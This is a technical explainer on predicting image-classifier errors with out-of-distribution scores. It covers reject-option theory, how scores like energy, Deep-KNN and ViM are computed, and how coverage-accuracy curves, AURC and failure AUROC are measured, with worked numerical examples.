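# Predicting classifier errors on individual inputs with out-of-distribution scores, and the trade-off between coverage and accuracy

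## What it means to predict a classifier's errors one input at a time

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "horse" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "healthy" for a tissue scan. Most image classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they return an answer for every input, even when the examples give no basis for one. Predicting errors one input at a time means giving each answer a score, so that the answers can be ranked by how likely they are to be wrong. A user can then discard the answers ranked most likely to be wrong, or send those inputs to a person. One candidate is an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is higher the less an input resembles the classifier's training data.

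Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*. They used PACS, a collection of pictures of the same few classes (elephants, guitars and so on) in four styles: photos, art images, sketches and cartoons. They trained a classifier on the photos, art images and sketches, then had it label every cartoon. The labels alone didn't show which ones were wrong. They then sorted the cartoons by an OOD score, which was the distance between a cartoon and the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The classifier had correctly labelled all nine of the lowest-scoring cartoons, but only two of the nine highest-scoring ones.

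### New appearances and new classes

In-distribution (ID) data comes from the same source as the training data. OOD data comes from a different source, such as a new hospital, camera or drawing style. Every cartoon in the example is therefore OOD, including the ones the classifier labels correctly, so knowing only that an input is OOD doesn't help much in predicting whether the classifier will mislabel it. How the new source differs from the old one matters more.

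Under covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance but still belong to the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mentions added noise, a move from handwritten to typed characters, and cartoon versions of natural images. These inputs still have a correct answer, and the classifier may well give it. Under new-class shift, some inputs belong to classes that the training data did not contain. If a classifier that separates cats from dogs receives a picture of an airplane, both of its possible answers are wrong.

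A closed-world test contains only known classes, while an open-world test also contains unknown ones. Müller and colleagues turned some of their closed-world tests into open-world ones by adding objects from unknown classes in a matching style. For example, they added sketches of alarm clocks and ambulances to a test on sketches.

The cartoon test comes from domain generalization, where the developer has training data from several domains (here, drawing styles) and must build a classifier for a new domain without any data from it in advance. The neighbouring field of domain adaptation allows unlabelled data from the new domain. When a hospital installs a diagnostic classifier from elsewhere, the developer has no data from that hospital on the first day of use, so nobody can tune a score or a rejection rule on its scans beforehand. Rejecting everything OOD would not help, since almost every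 input from a new domain is OOD and the classifier would answer almost nothing.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

- Is this input unusual, compared with the training data?
- Is the classifier's prediction for this input wrong?
- How accurate is the classifier on this whole batch of inputs?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input is unusual. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, treats this as a yes-or-no decision. The detector computes a score from the input and the classifier, and declares the input OOD if the score reaches a threshold. The correct decision depends on where the input came from, not on the label the classifier gave it.

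In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most papers on OOD detection present it as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes, but test whether it finds outliers rather than mistakes. They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is arguably an outlier, but if the classifier answers "ape", there is no mistake to catch. People can also disagree about whether such an ape is an outlier, while it is much easier to settle whether the answer was right. The same mismatch occurred with the two cartoons that ranked among the nine most unfamiliar pictures but still got the correct label.

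In-distribution (ID) inputs that a classifier mislabels are just as easy to find. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on 10,000 other digits from the same collection. It misclassified 1.69% of them, or about 170 digits. Its softmax confidence, the largest class probability it outputs for an input, averaged 86% on those errors. A perfect OOD detector would flag none of them, because they are all ID.

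Criticisms of OOD scores as OOD detectors don't always apply when the scores are used to predict errors. Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a classifier's uncertainty measure doubt about which known class fits, so they flag ambiguous ID inputs and miss OOD inputs that share features with a known class. Distance-based scores can also miss OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, a distance score separated the dogs from the ID images barely better than chance. All of these are failures at OOD detection, but flagging an ambiguous ID image is useful for error prediction because the classifier is more likely to get it wrong. Missing the dogs is a failure at both tasks, since any label the classifier can give a dog is wrong.

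Progress on one task can even come with losses on the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained it once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. CutMix made it easier to tell handwritten digits from the photographs. But when they discarded the least confident answers on ordinary photographs, more errors remained among the rest with CutMix, averaged over all rejection rates. They propose keeping two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input is ID and one for whether to trust the label.

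A classifier's accuracy on a batch of inputs does not show which ones it got wrong. If it gets 85% of a hospital's 1,000 scans right, a correct estimate of that figure may be enough to decide whether to use the classifier there, but not to find the 150 scans that need a second look. A score that ranks the scans could help find them, but it would not give the number of errors. Even if every wrong answer ranked above every right one, the order alone would not show where the wrong answers end, so there could be 15 of them or 150.

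### The reject option

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is almost seventy years old. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, where poor printing and noise in the device corrupt the signal. One of Chow's criteria for an optimal design was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, and the resulting design had one channel for each character and one for rejection. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) gave an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

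*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes out Chow's rule for two classes, +1 and −1. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost c, with c below one half, and let p be the probability that the input belongs to class +1. Then:

- answer +1 if p > 1 − c
- reject if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c
- answer −1 if p < c

The answer +1 is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is 1 − p, and it is better than rejection exactly when 1 − p is less than c, the loss from rejecting. With c = 0.2, the classifier should answer +1 whenever p exceeds 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. The exact probability is therefore unnecessary, and a score on any scale is enough if it puts the inputs in the right order and the threshold is set correctly.

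Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied what a learner can guarantee from a finite training sample. They adopted the name selective classification and described a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), in which f supplies the label and g decides whether to accept the input. They assumed there was no noise, meaning that some rule in the set of candidates labels every input correctly. If that set is finite, the learner can achieve zero error without rejecting everything. It keeps all the rules that fit the training sample and rejects any input on which they disagree. The correct rule is always among those kept, so any label they agree on is right. If the set is infinite, zero error can require rejecting every input, as it does for linear classifiers under some input distributions.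 El-Yaniv and Wiener also note that their optimal rejection rule differs from the heuristic that was already common, which was to threshold the classifier's soft outputs.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their method takes a trained classifier and a target error rate, and chooses which inputs to accept so that the error rate among them stays within the target with high probability. Like the 2010 results, this guarantee depends on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover inputs in a new drawing style.

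Hendrycks and Gimpel had meanwhile tested softmax confidence on both misclassified and OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. A random CIFAR-10 test image had higher confidence than a random picture from a separate collection of scenes 95% of the time. The confidence values themselves were misleading, since the digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But ranking inputs by confidence was still informative, and rejection depends on that ranking.

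Softmax confidence did not always detect both errors and out-of-distribution inputs well. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* text to label words with their parts of speech. Softmax confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones 96% of the time, but ranked newspaper words above words from weblogs only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The weblogs were unusually close in style to the newspaper. This failure may not matter to a user who only wants to know which words have the wrong label.

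Müller and colleagues coined the term "incompetence score" for any score that is higher for inputs the classifier is more likely to get wrong. Softmax confidence with its sign flipped is one example. They used nine existing OOD scores as incompetence scores, all of which work on a trained classifier without retraining it. This assumes, as they acknowledge, that the classifier is competent on familiar inputs and incompetent on unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar cartoons that were classified correctly and the familiar digits that were misclassified show that this does not hold for every input. Rejection only requires a tendency strong enough that errors are more common among high-scoring inputs.

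### Competence region, coverage and selective accuracy

Write f for the classifier, s(x) for the incompetence score of an input x, and α for the threshold, the score above which the user rejects an input. The competence region is the set of inputs at or below the threshold:

X(α) = {x : s(x) ≤ α}

In the notation of El-Yaniv and Wiener, g(x) is 1 inside this region and 0 outside it. Now take a dataset D in which each input x has a true label y. Coverage is the share of inputs that the rule accepts, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those inputs only:

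Coverage(α) = (number of inputs in D with s(x) ≤ α) / (number of inputs in D)

A(α) = (number of inputs in D with s(x) ≤ α and f(x) = y) / (number of inputs in D with s(x) ≤ α)

Selective risk is 1 − A(α). Computing selective accuracy requires labels, which are usually unavailable in a new domain. A user there can still compute coverage on the first day, because it doesn't depend on labels.

The eighteen cartoons from the opening example illustrate the arithmetic, although they come from the extremes of the ranking and are not a representative sample. Accepting all eighteen gives a coverage of 100% and a selective accuracy of 11/18, or 61%. Setting the threshold between the two groups lowers coverage to 50% and raises selective accuracy to 100%.

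On the full set of cartoons, the trade-off was less favourable, but the gain in accuracy was still substantial. Müller and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images and repeated the test with nine classifiers. With the nearest-neighbour distance as the score, median coverage on the cartoons was 63%. Accuracy on the accepted cartoons was 14 percentage points higher than on all cartoons, and about one point below the accuracy on ID data. Rejecting more than a third of the cartoons therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost to the change of style.

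Raising α can only add inputs to the competence region, so coverage never falls as α rises. Selective accuracy can rise or fall, depending on the score. When α is large enough, the region includes every input, and selective accuracy A(α) equals the classifier's accuracy on the whole domain. Müller and colleagues call a score admissible if selective accuracy on the new domain falls steadily as α rises, for any mild covariate shift. Experiments cannot confirm that a score meets this criterion, because they cover only some of the possible shifts.

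An input from an unknown class has no correct label among the classifier's options, so by convention accepting it always counts as an error. The joint measure in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* counts every accepted OOD input as an error. This is right when all the OOD inputs come from unknown classes, the case it was designed for. Under covariate shift, however, it would penalise the classifier even for correct predictions, such as labelling a cartoon elephant "elephant".

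## Computing an out-of-distribution score for each input

All nine scores that Müller and colleagues used start from values that the trained classifier computes while classifying an input. Some scores need only these values, while others also need a set of in-distribution images for comparison.

### Features, logits and softmax

A neural-network classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, the penultimate-layer features. ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, produces 512 of them. The last layer then gives each class a logit, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Write h for the features, W for the weights (one row per class) and b for the constants. The logits are then:

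z = Wh + b

The classifier answers with the class that has the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits of K classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Computing the logits from the features and applying softmax both discard information. With ten classes and 512 features, the weight matrix W has ten rows, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Softmax then removes the overall level of the logits. Adding 6 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by exp(6), so the probabilities stay the same.

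In every formula below, a higher score means a less familiar input, which is why several of them begin with a minus sign.

### Scores computed from the logits

Three of the scores need only the logits:

- Softmax confidence: s = −max p_k
- Maximum logit: s = −max z_k
- Energy: s = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their general formula includes a temperature, which is 1 in the version above. The logarithm is natural, and the sum inside it is the denominator of the softmax formula.

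For an input with logits 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 62.99. The softmax confidence is 54.60/62.99, or 0.867, and the energy is −log 62.99, or −4.14. The table compares this input with two others.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 4 | −4.14 |
| 10, 8, 6 | 0.867 | 10 | −10.14 |
| 10, 9.8, 0 | 0.550 | 10 | −10.60 |

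The first two inputs have the same softmax confidence because the gaps between their logits are the same, but their maximum logits differ by 6, and so do their energies. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of softmax confidence equals the energy plus the maximum logit. This is −4.143 + 4 for the first input and −10.143 + 10 for the second. Both sums are −0.143 because the second input's maximum logit is higher by 6 and its energy is lower by 6.

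Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which matters when an unfamiliar input produces weak evidence for every class. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its softmax confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 test photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

In the third row of the table, the level of the logits doesn't help predict an error. The classifier scores two classes almost equally, so the risk of an error is high, and softmax confidence drops to 0.550. But the maximum logit is the same as in the second row, and energy ranks this input as the most familiar of the three, because two large logits add up to more evidence than one. Energy and maximum logit measure how much evidence there is for any known class, not how uncertain the choice between classes is.

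The case for using energy as an out-of-distribution score rests mainly on experiments. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of ID inputs. However, the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when all of an input's logits rise or fall by the same amount. Such a shift does change the energy, so the loss itself does not force familiar inputs to have lower energy.

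In those experiments, with thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, softmax confidence also accepted an average of 51% of the images from six OOD collections, while energy accepted 33%. Another common measure, the OOD AUROC, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so guessing would give 50%. Energy had a slightly higher average AUROC than softmax confidence (91.9% against 90.9%), but a lower one on house numbers and on pictures of textures.

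The fourth logit-based score, energy with clipped activations, is also known as ReAct. It replaces each feature h_i with min(h_i, L), runs the last layer again and computes the energy of the new logits. The limit L is a high percentile of the features of ID training images. Suppose L is 2 and a feature adds its own value to the "dog" logit. If the feature has a value of 9 on an unusual image, it adds 9 to the logit without clipping and only 2 with clipping. ReAct uses the new logits only for the score and still takes the label from the original logits.

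ReAct helps when OOD images produce unusually large features, which they don't always do. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted each image's features by size and averaged them. The largest features were higher for OOD images than for ID images on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but lower on a CIFAR-10 network. In line with this, clipping raised the OOD AUROC of energy from 84.0% to 87.2% on ImageNet but lowered it from 90.0% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10.

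### Scores computed from the features

A score that works on the features directly can also use the directions that the last layer ignores. The simplest one, Deep-KNN, measures the distance to the nearest training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it as follows:

1. Run every ID training image through the network and collect its features.
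2. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1, and store the results.
3. For a new image, compute the features and divide them by their length in the same way.
4. Compute the distance from the new vector to every stored vector. The score is the k-th smallest distance.

Suppose there are only two features and the stored vectors are (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). A new image has features (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8), and its distances to the stored vectors are 0.89, 0.63 and 0.28. A second image has features (0, 2). Its normalised vector is (0, 1), and its distances are 1.41, 1.20 and 0.89. With k = 1 the two images' scores are 0.28 and 0.89, and with k = 2 they are 0.63 and 1.20. The second image has the higher score for both values of k, so it is less familiar than the first.

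A drawback of normalisation is that it discards the magnitude of the features. An image with features (0.3, 0.4) gets the same score as the one with (3, 4), although its logits will usually be much lower. Their energy scores would reflect that difference. However, Sun and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier, and they consider normalisation one of the keys to making it work.

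The choice of k also matters. With k = 1, a single odd training image can make similar odd images look familiar. With a large k, images from a class with fewer than k training examples look unfamiliar even when they are typical of that class. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Müller and colleagues used k = 1 throughout, after checking on ID data from PACS.

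Mahalanobis distance summarises the training images instead of storing them. It uses the labels to compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the usual variation:

s = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two features vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with 0.5. An image 2 above the class mean on the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1, while an image 2 above it on the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16, because training images almost never differ that much from the mean on the second feature.

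Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape for every class. Sun and colleagues tested this and found that the features of every class departed significantly from such a distribution. The effect on OOD detection depended on the images. On the same CIFAR-10 network, with 95% of ID images accepted, Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9% of house-number images and nearest-neighbour distance 28%. For photographs of places, they wrongly accepted 84% and 48% respectively. Averaged over all five OOD collections, the rates were 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 29% for nearest-neighbour distance.

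A Gaussian mixture model relaxes the assumption about shape. It describes the training features as a blend of J clouds, each with its own weight π_j, mean μ_j and covariance Σ_j. The score is the negative log-density of the new features under this blend:

s = −log[π_1 N(h; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_J N(h; μ_J, Σ_J)]

N is the Gaussian density. The clouds don't have to match the classes, so the standard fitting procedure needs no labels, and one class can occupy several clouds. This extra freedom requires more data. With 512 features, each full covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, so ten clouds need about 1.3 million numbers, which is a lot to estimate from 50,000 images. A cloud that is too wide will also cover regions that contain no training images, and OOD inputs there will score like training images.

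Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for a small number of directions that account for most of the variation in the training features. Write μ for the mean training features and V for a matrix whose columns are those directions. The score is the part of h that these directions cannot reproduce:

s = ‖(h − μ) − VVᵀ(h − μ)‖

PCA reconstruction error detects new combinations of features but misses extreme values of familiar combinations. Suppose the training features have mean (0, 0) and lie close to the diagonal line on which both features are equal. The best reconstruction of (3, 1) from that line is (2, 2), which leaves an error of (1, −1), with length 1.41. The point (100, 100) lies exactly on the line, so its error is zero even if no training image is near it.

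Virtual-logit matching (ViM) adds an error of this kind to the energy score. Write r(h) for the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. The score is:

s = α‖r(h)‖ − log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The first term acts like the logit of an extra class for "none of the above". The constant α puts it on the same scale as the real logits, and is usually set so that the average extra logit on training images equals their average maximum logit. The input with logits 10, 8 and 6 has an energy of −10.14. If its extra logit is 2, the ViM score is −8.14. If the extra logit is 9, the score rises to −1.14, although softmax confidence is 0.867 in both cases.

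ViM can therefore flag an image with unusual features even when its logits give a confident prediction. Because ViM adds the two parts, very large logits can also offset a large error outside the main directions. ViM may even score an extreme point like (100, 100) as especially familiar, because the point has no such error and may produce large logits.

### What each score requires

Each score uses the same single run of the network that classifies the image. In the table, K is the number of classes, m the number of features, n the number of stored images and d the number of principal directions.

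| Score | What the user fits on ID training images | Numbers to store | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy | Nothing | None | A few operations per class |
| ReAct | The clipping limit | 1 | Clipping and a second run of the last layer |
| Deep-KNN | Nothing, but collects all features | n × m | A search through n stored vectors |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and a shared covariance, using labels | K × m + m × m | One distance per class |
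| Gaussian mixture | Weights, means and covariances of the clouds | About m²/2 per cloud | One density per cloud |
| PCA error | The mean and the principal directions | About d × m | One projection |
| ViM | The principal directions and α | About d × m | One projection and the energy |

Deep-KNN needs the most memory because it stores features of the training images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 512 features each at four bytes per feature, this takes about 100 megabytes. For ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training images and 2,048 features each from the larger ResNet-50, it takes about 10 gigabytes. Speed is less of a problem. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for similarity search, and note that approximate searches take milliseconds even among billions of images. Müller and colleagues used at most 50,000 images to fit any score, a limit that affected only the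 largest of their six datasets.

Mahalanobis distance takes little compute to evaluate, but the user must first invert the covariance matrix Σ. If some features are nearly copies of one another, the inverse is numerically unstable, and tiny differences between images can produce huge distances.

None of the nine scores can distinguish two images with the same penultimate features, however different the images look. Training a network to classify only airplanes, cats and trucks does not reward features that separate cats from dogs. This may help explain why a distance score barely distinguished dogs from ID images in the test by Li and colleagues.

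Some information is lost just before the penultimate layer. For each feature, many image networks compute a grid of responses, one for each region of the picture, and keep only the average. Responses of 8, 0, 0 and 0 therefore give the same result as four responses of 2. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) restores some of this information by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to each average. In a test of nearest-neighbour distance on Swin-B, an image transformer, this reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 69% to 37% without retraining. The threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet test images.

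### Mistakes that spoil a score

The easiest mistake is to get the direction of the score wrong. Guglielmo and Masana define their scores so that higher values mean more familiar inputs, and Sun and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance for the same reason. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, uses higher values for less familiar inputs. A user who mixes the two conventions will keep the worst inputs and reject the best. To check the direction quickly, a user can compare the average scores of correctly classified and misclassified images, using labelled ID images that the classifier did not see in training. If higher scores mean less familiar inputs, the misclassified images should usually have the higher average.

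Another mistake is to use the same images to fit a score and to set its threshold. The effect is extreme for Deep-KNN with k = 1. Each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so a threshold that accepts 95% of training images would be zero and would reject every new image that isn't an exact copy of a training image. Other scores are less affected, but a network is usually more confident on its training images than on new ones, and fitted means and covariances match the images used to fit them unusually well. Müller and colleagues therefore fitted the scores on ID training data, computed the thresholds on separate ID validation data and measured ID accuracy on a third set.

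This separation is harder to keep when a classifier is supplied without its training data. Guglielmo and Masana, for instance, lacked some of the training data for their networks and fitted ViM on evaluation data instead. A user without the training data can collect new ID images, but should use one part for fitting and another for setting the threshold.

Numerical rounding is harder to notice because it produces no error message. Networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. With two classes, softmax confidence is 1/[1 + exp(−g)], where g is the gap between the two logits. Once g exceeds about 17, exp(−g) is too small to change the sum when added to 1, so the computed confidence is exactly 1. Inputs with gaps of 20 and 30 then get the same score and can't be ranked by it.

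Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when they stored logits with 16 bits to save disk space and the ranking of errors got much worse. Going back to 32 bits only partly solved it. The table shows their results for a vision transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) on BREEDS, a test built from ImageNet photographs. AURC is the error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. Failure AUROC is the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a higher incompetence score than a random correct one.

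| Precision | Confidence rounded to 1 | AURC × 1,000 | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 80.2% | 11.43 | 72.7% |
| 32-bit | 52.6% | 4.56 | 88.9% |
| 64-bit | 0.4% | 1.89 | 94.4% |

The default 32-bit setting more than doubled AURC, although the classifier and its labels were the same. The increase was largest for classifiers that are accurate and very confident. For an older type of network on the same test, AURC rose only from 12.84 to 12.89. A comparison between softmax confidence and another score can therefore be wrong just because the softmax values were rounded.

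Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before applying softmax, or dividing them all by a constant first (temperature scaling). With more than two classes, dividing by a constant can change the order of the inputs slightly. Another option is to skip the probability and compute the following score from the logits, where m is the top class:

s = log[sum of exp(z_k) over all classes except m] − z_m

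It ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does but, like maximum logit and energy, has no ceiling at 1. Computing energy directly from its formula can cause overflow, because exp(z) is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number once the logit z exceeds about 88. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them before taking exponentials, then adding it back after taking the logarithm, prevents this.

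### Which scores lead OOD benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods under the same conditions and found that none was consistently the best. The table gives the OOD AUROC, in percent, for seven of the nine scores. Near-OOD images, such as photographs of objects from other classes, are hard to tell from ID images. Far-OOD images are easier to distinguish, and for CIFAR-10 they include digits, textures and scenes.

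| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| Deep-KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |

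Of the seven methods, Deep-KNN ranks first on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but second to last for ImageNet, where plain softmax confidence beats it by five points.

Newer scores mostly edit the features before computing the energy, as ReAct does. ASH sets most of the features to zero, and one version also enlarges the rest. SCALE enlarges all the features by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest. In the 2026 comparison by Guglielmo and Masana, SCALE was the best method for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an OOD AUROC of 90.4%. On a vision transformer, its AUROC fell to 68.6%, below that of plain energy, and the version of ASH that enlarges features fell to 22.7%, far worse than guessing. Many recent networks have negative features, so the total can be close to zero or negative, which stops the enlarging factor from working as intended.

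Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, replaces an image's largest feature with the average largest feature of ID images, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. It had the highest OOD AUROC in five of their eight combinations of dataset and network. Hassan and colleagues also found that the best choice depends on the network. With their enriched features, nearest-neighbour distance did best on the recent networks Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, while SCALE did best on older ones such as ResNet-50.

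Each paper proposes a new method and reports that it does well, which is a reason for some caution about their rankings. Their figures for the older scores also differ. For plain energy on ConvNeXt-B, Guglielmo and Masana report an average OOD AUROC of 59%, while Hassan and colleagues report 87%. The two groups used partly different OOD images, and the trained weights may also have differed. A user therefore can't assume that the best score in a published comparison will do as well on another network.

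These benchmarks also have the mismatch Jaeger and colleagues criticised, because they test whether a score detects OOD inputs, not classifier errors. If a score outperforms others on one of these benchmarks, that is therefore weak evidence that it predicts errors well.

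## Measuring whether a score ranks errors, and what rejection gains

OOD benchmarks don't test error prediction, so a user has to test it directly, on labelled data that wasn't used to develop the classifier or the score. Held-out ID data is the easiest to get, but it only shows how well the score ranks errors on ID inputs. To test the score on a new domain, the user needs labelled data from that domain or from a stand-in, such as a drawing style that the developer left out of training.

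### The coverage-accuracy curve

The test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every labelled input, and record the score and whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0).
2. Sort the inputs from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Accept the first input, then the first two, and so on up to all N.
4. Each time, record the coverage (k/N with k inputs accepted) and the selective accuracy.

Suppose that ten inputs, sorted by score, give the results 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

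| Inputs accepted | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right each time | 10% to 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | wrong | 60% | 83.3% | 0.167 |
| 7 | right | 70% | 85.7% | 0.143 |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 75.0% | 0.250 |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 66.7% | 0.333 |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 60.0% | 0.400 |

Sending the two highest-scoring inputs to a person raises the classifier's accuracy on the rest from 60% to 75%. Sending the top five raises it to 100%.

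The curve rises slightly at a coverage of 70% because the seventh answer is right. Selective accuracy is a running average, so every right answer raises it unless it is already 100%. On real data, the curve is jagged at low coverage, where one error among ten accepted inputs lowers selective accuracy by ten percentage points. A small rise is harmless, but if the curve keeps rising over hundreds of inputs, the score has ranked a group of easy inputs behind harder ones.

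The curve has no point at zero coverage, because selective accuracy would be 0/0. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) leaves the risk undefined there. If a program reports zero risk instead, a rule that rejects every input looks perfect.

Inputs with the same score also need care, because sorting puts them in an arbitrary order. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier public program treated each tied input as a separate step, which added considerable noise when many confidences were exactly 0 or 1. Gogulapati instead averages the risk over all possible orders of the tied inputs.

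### The best possible curve and the random one

Let a be the classifier's accuracy on all inputs. At coverage c, the right answers among the accepted inputs can make up at most a share c of the whole dataset, because the user accepts no more than that. They also can't exceed a, because there are no more right answers to accept. Dividing the smaller of the two by c gives the best possible selective accuracy:

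best accuracy at coverage c = min(1, a/c)

For the ten inputs, a is 0.6. The best curve stays at 100% accuracy up to 60% coverage, then falls to 85.7%, 75%, 66.7% and 60% at coverages of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The example's curve matches the best curve except at 60% coverage, where its accuracy is 83.3% instead of 100%.

With a random score, the accepted inputs are a random sample at every coverage, so the expected accuracy is always a and the curve is flat at 60%. A score can also do worse than random. If the user read the score in the wrong direction, the ten results would be in reverse order and accuracy would be 0% up to 30% coverage.

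Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance below the best curve the selective-classification gap. Even an excellent score usually leaves a gap, because some errors are unpredictable. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time on clear images and 30% of the time on blurred ones, with equal numbers of each, and nothing else about an image helps predict an error. Overall accuracy is again 60%. At 50% coverage, the formula gives an upper bound of 100%, but the best any score can do is accept only the clear images, which gives 90% accuracy.

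### AURC

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, reduces the curve to one number. With R_k for the selective risk after accepting k inputs, it is:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N

In the example, the ten risks add up to 1.293, so AURC, their mean, is 0.129. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret AURC as the expected risk when coverage is picked uniformly at random.

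Programs calculate the area under the curve in different ways. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which gives 0.109 for the same ten inputs. Without ties, the difference is at most 1/(2N), which hardly matters with 10,000 inputs. With a few dozen, a user should compute all the figures with the same program.

AURC is hard to judge without knowing what was achievable. The best order of the ten answers, with all six right ones first, has an AURC of 0.113, and a random order has an expected AURC of 0.400. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, rescales AURC so that the best order gets 0 and a random order gets 1:

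relative AURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (random AURC − best AURC)

For the example this is 0.017/0.287, or 0.06.

Rescaling matters most when a user compares different classifiers. With many inputs, the best possible AURC for a classifier with accuracy a approaches (1 − a) + a ln a, which is 0.094 at 60% accuracy. A classifier with 95% accuracy gets a lower, and so better, AURC of 0.05 with a random score, even though that score carries no information about its errors.

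### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the share of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with ties counting as one half. The example's four wrong and six right answers make 24 pairs. Only one pair, the sixth and seventh inputs, is in the wrong order, so failure AUROC is 23/24, or 95.8%. A score with no information about errors gets 50%. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports both failure AUROC and AURC for its candidate scores.

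The number of errors limits how precisely a user can measure failure AUROC. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, made only 81 errors on 1,000 labelled images, so any estimate from those images depends on where the 81 errors rank.

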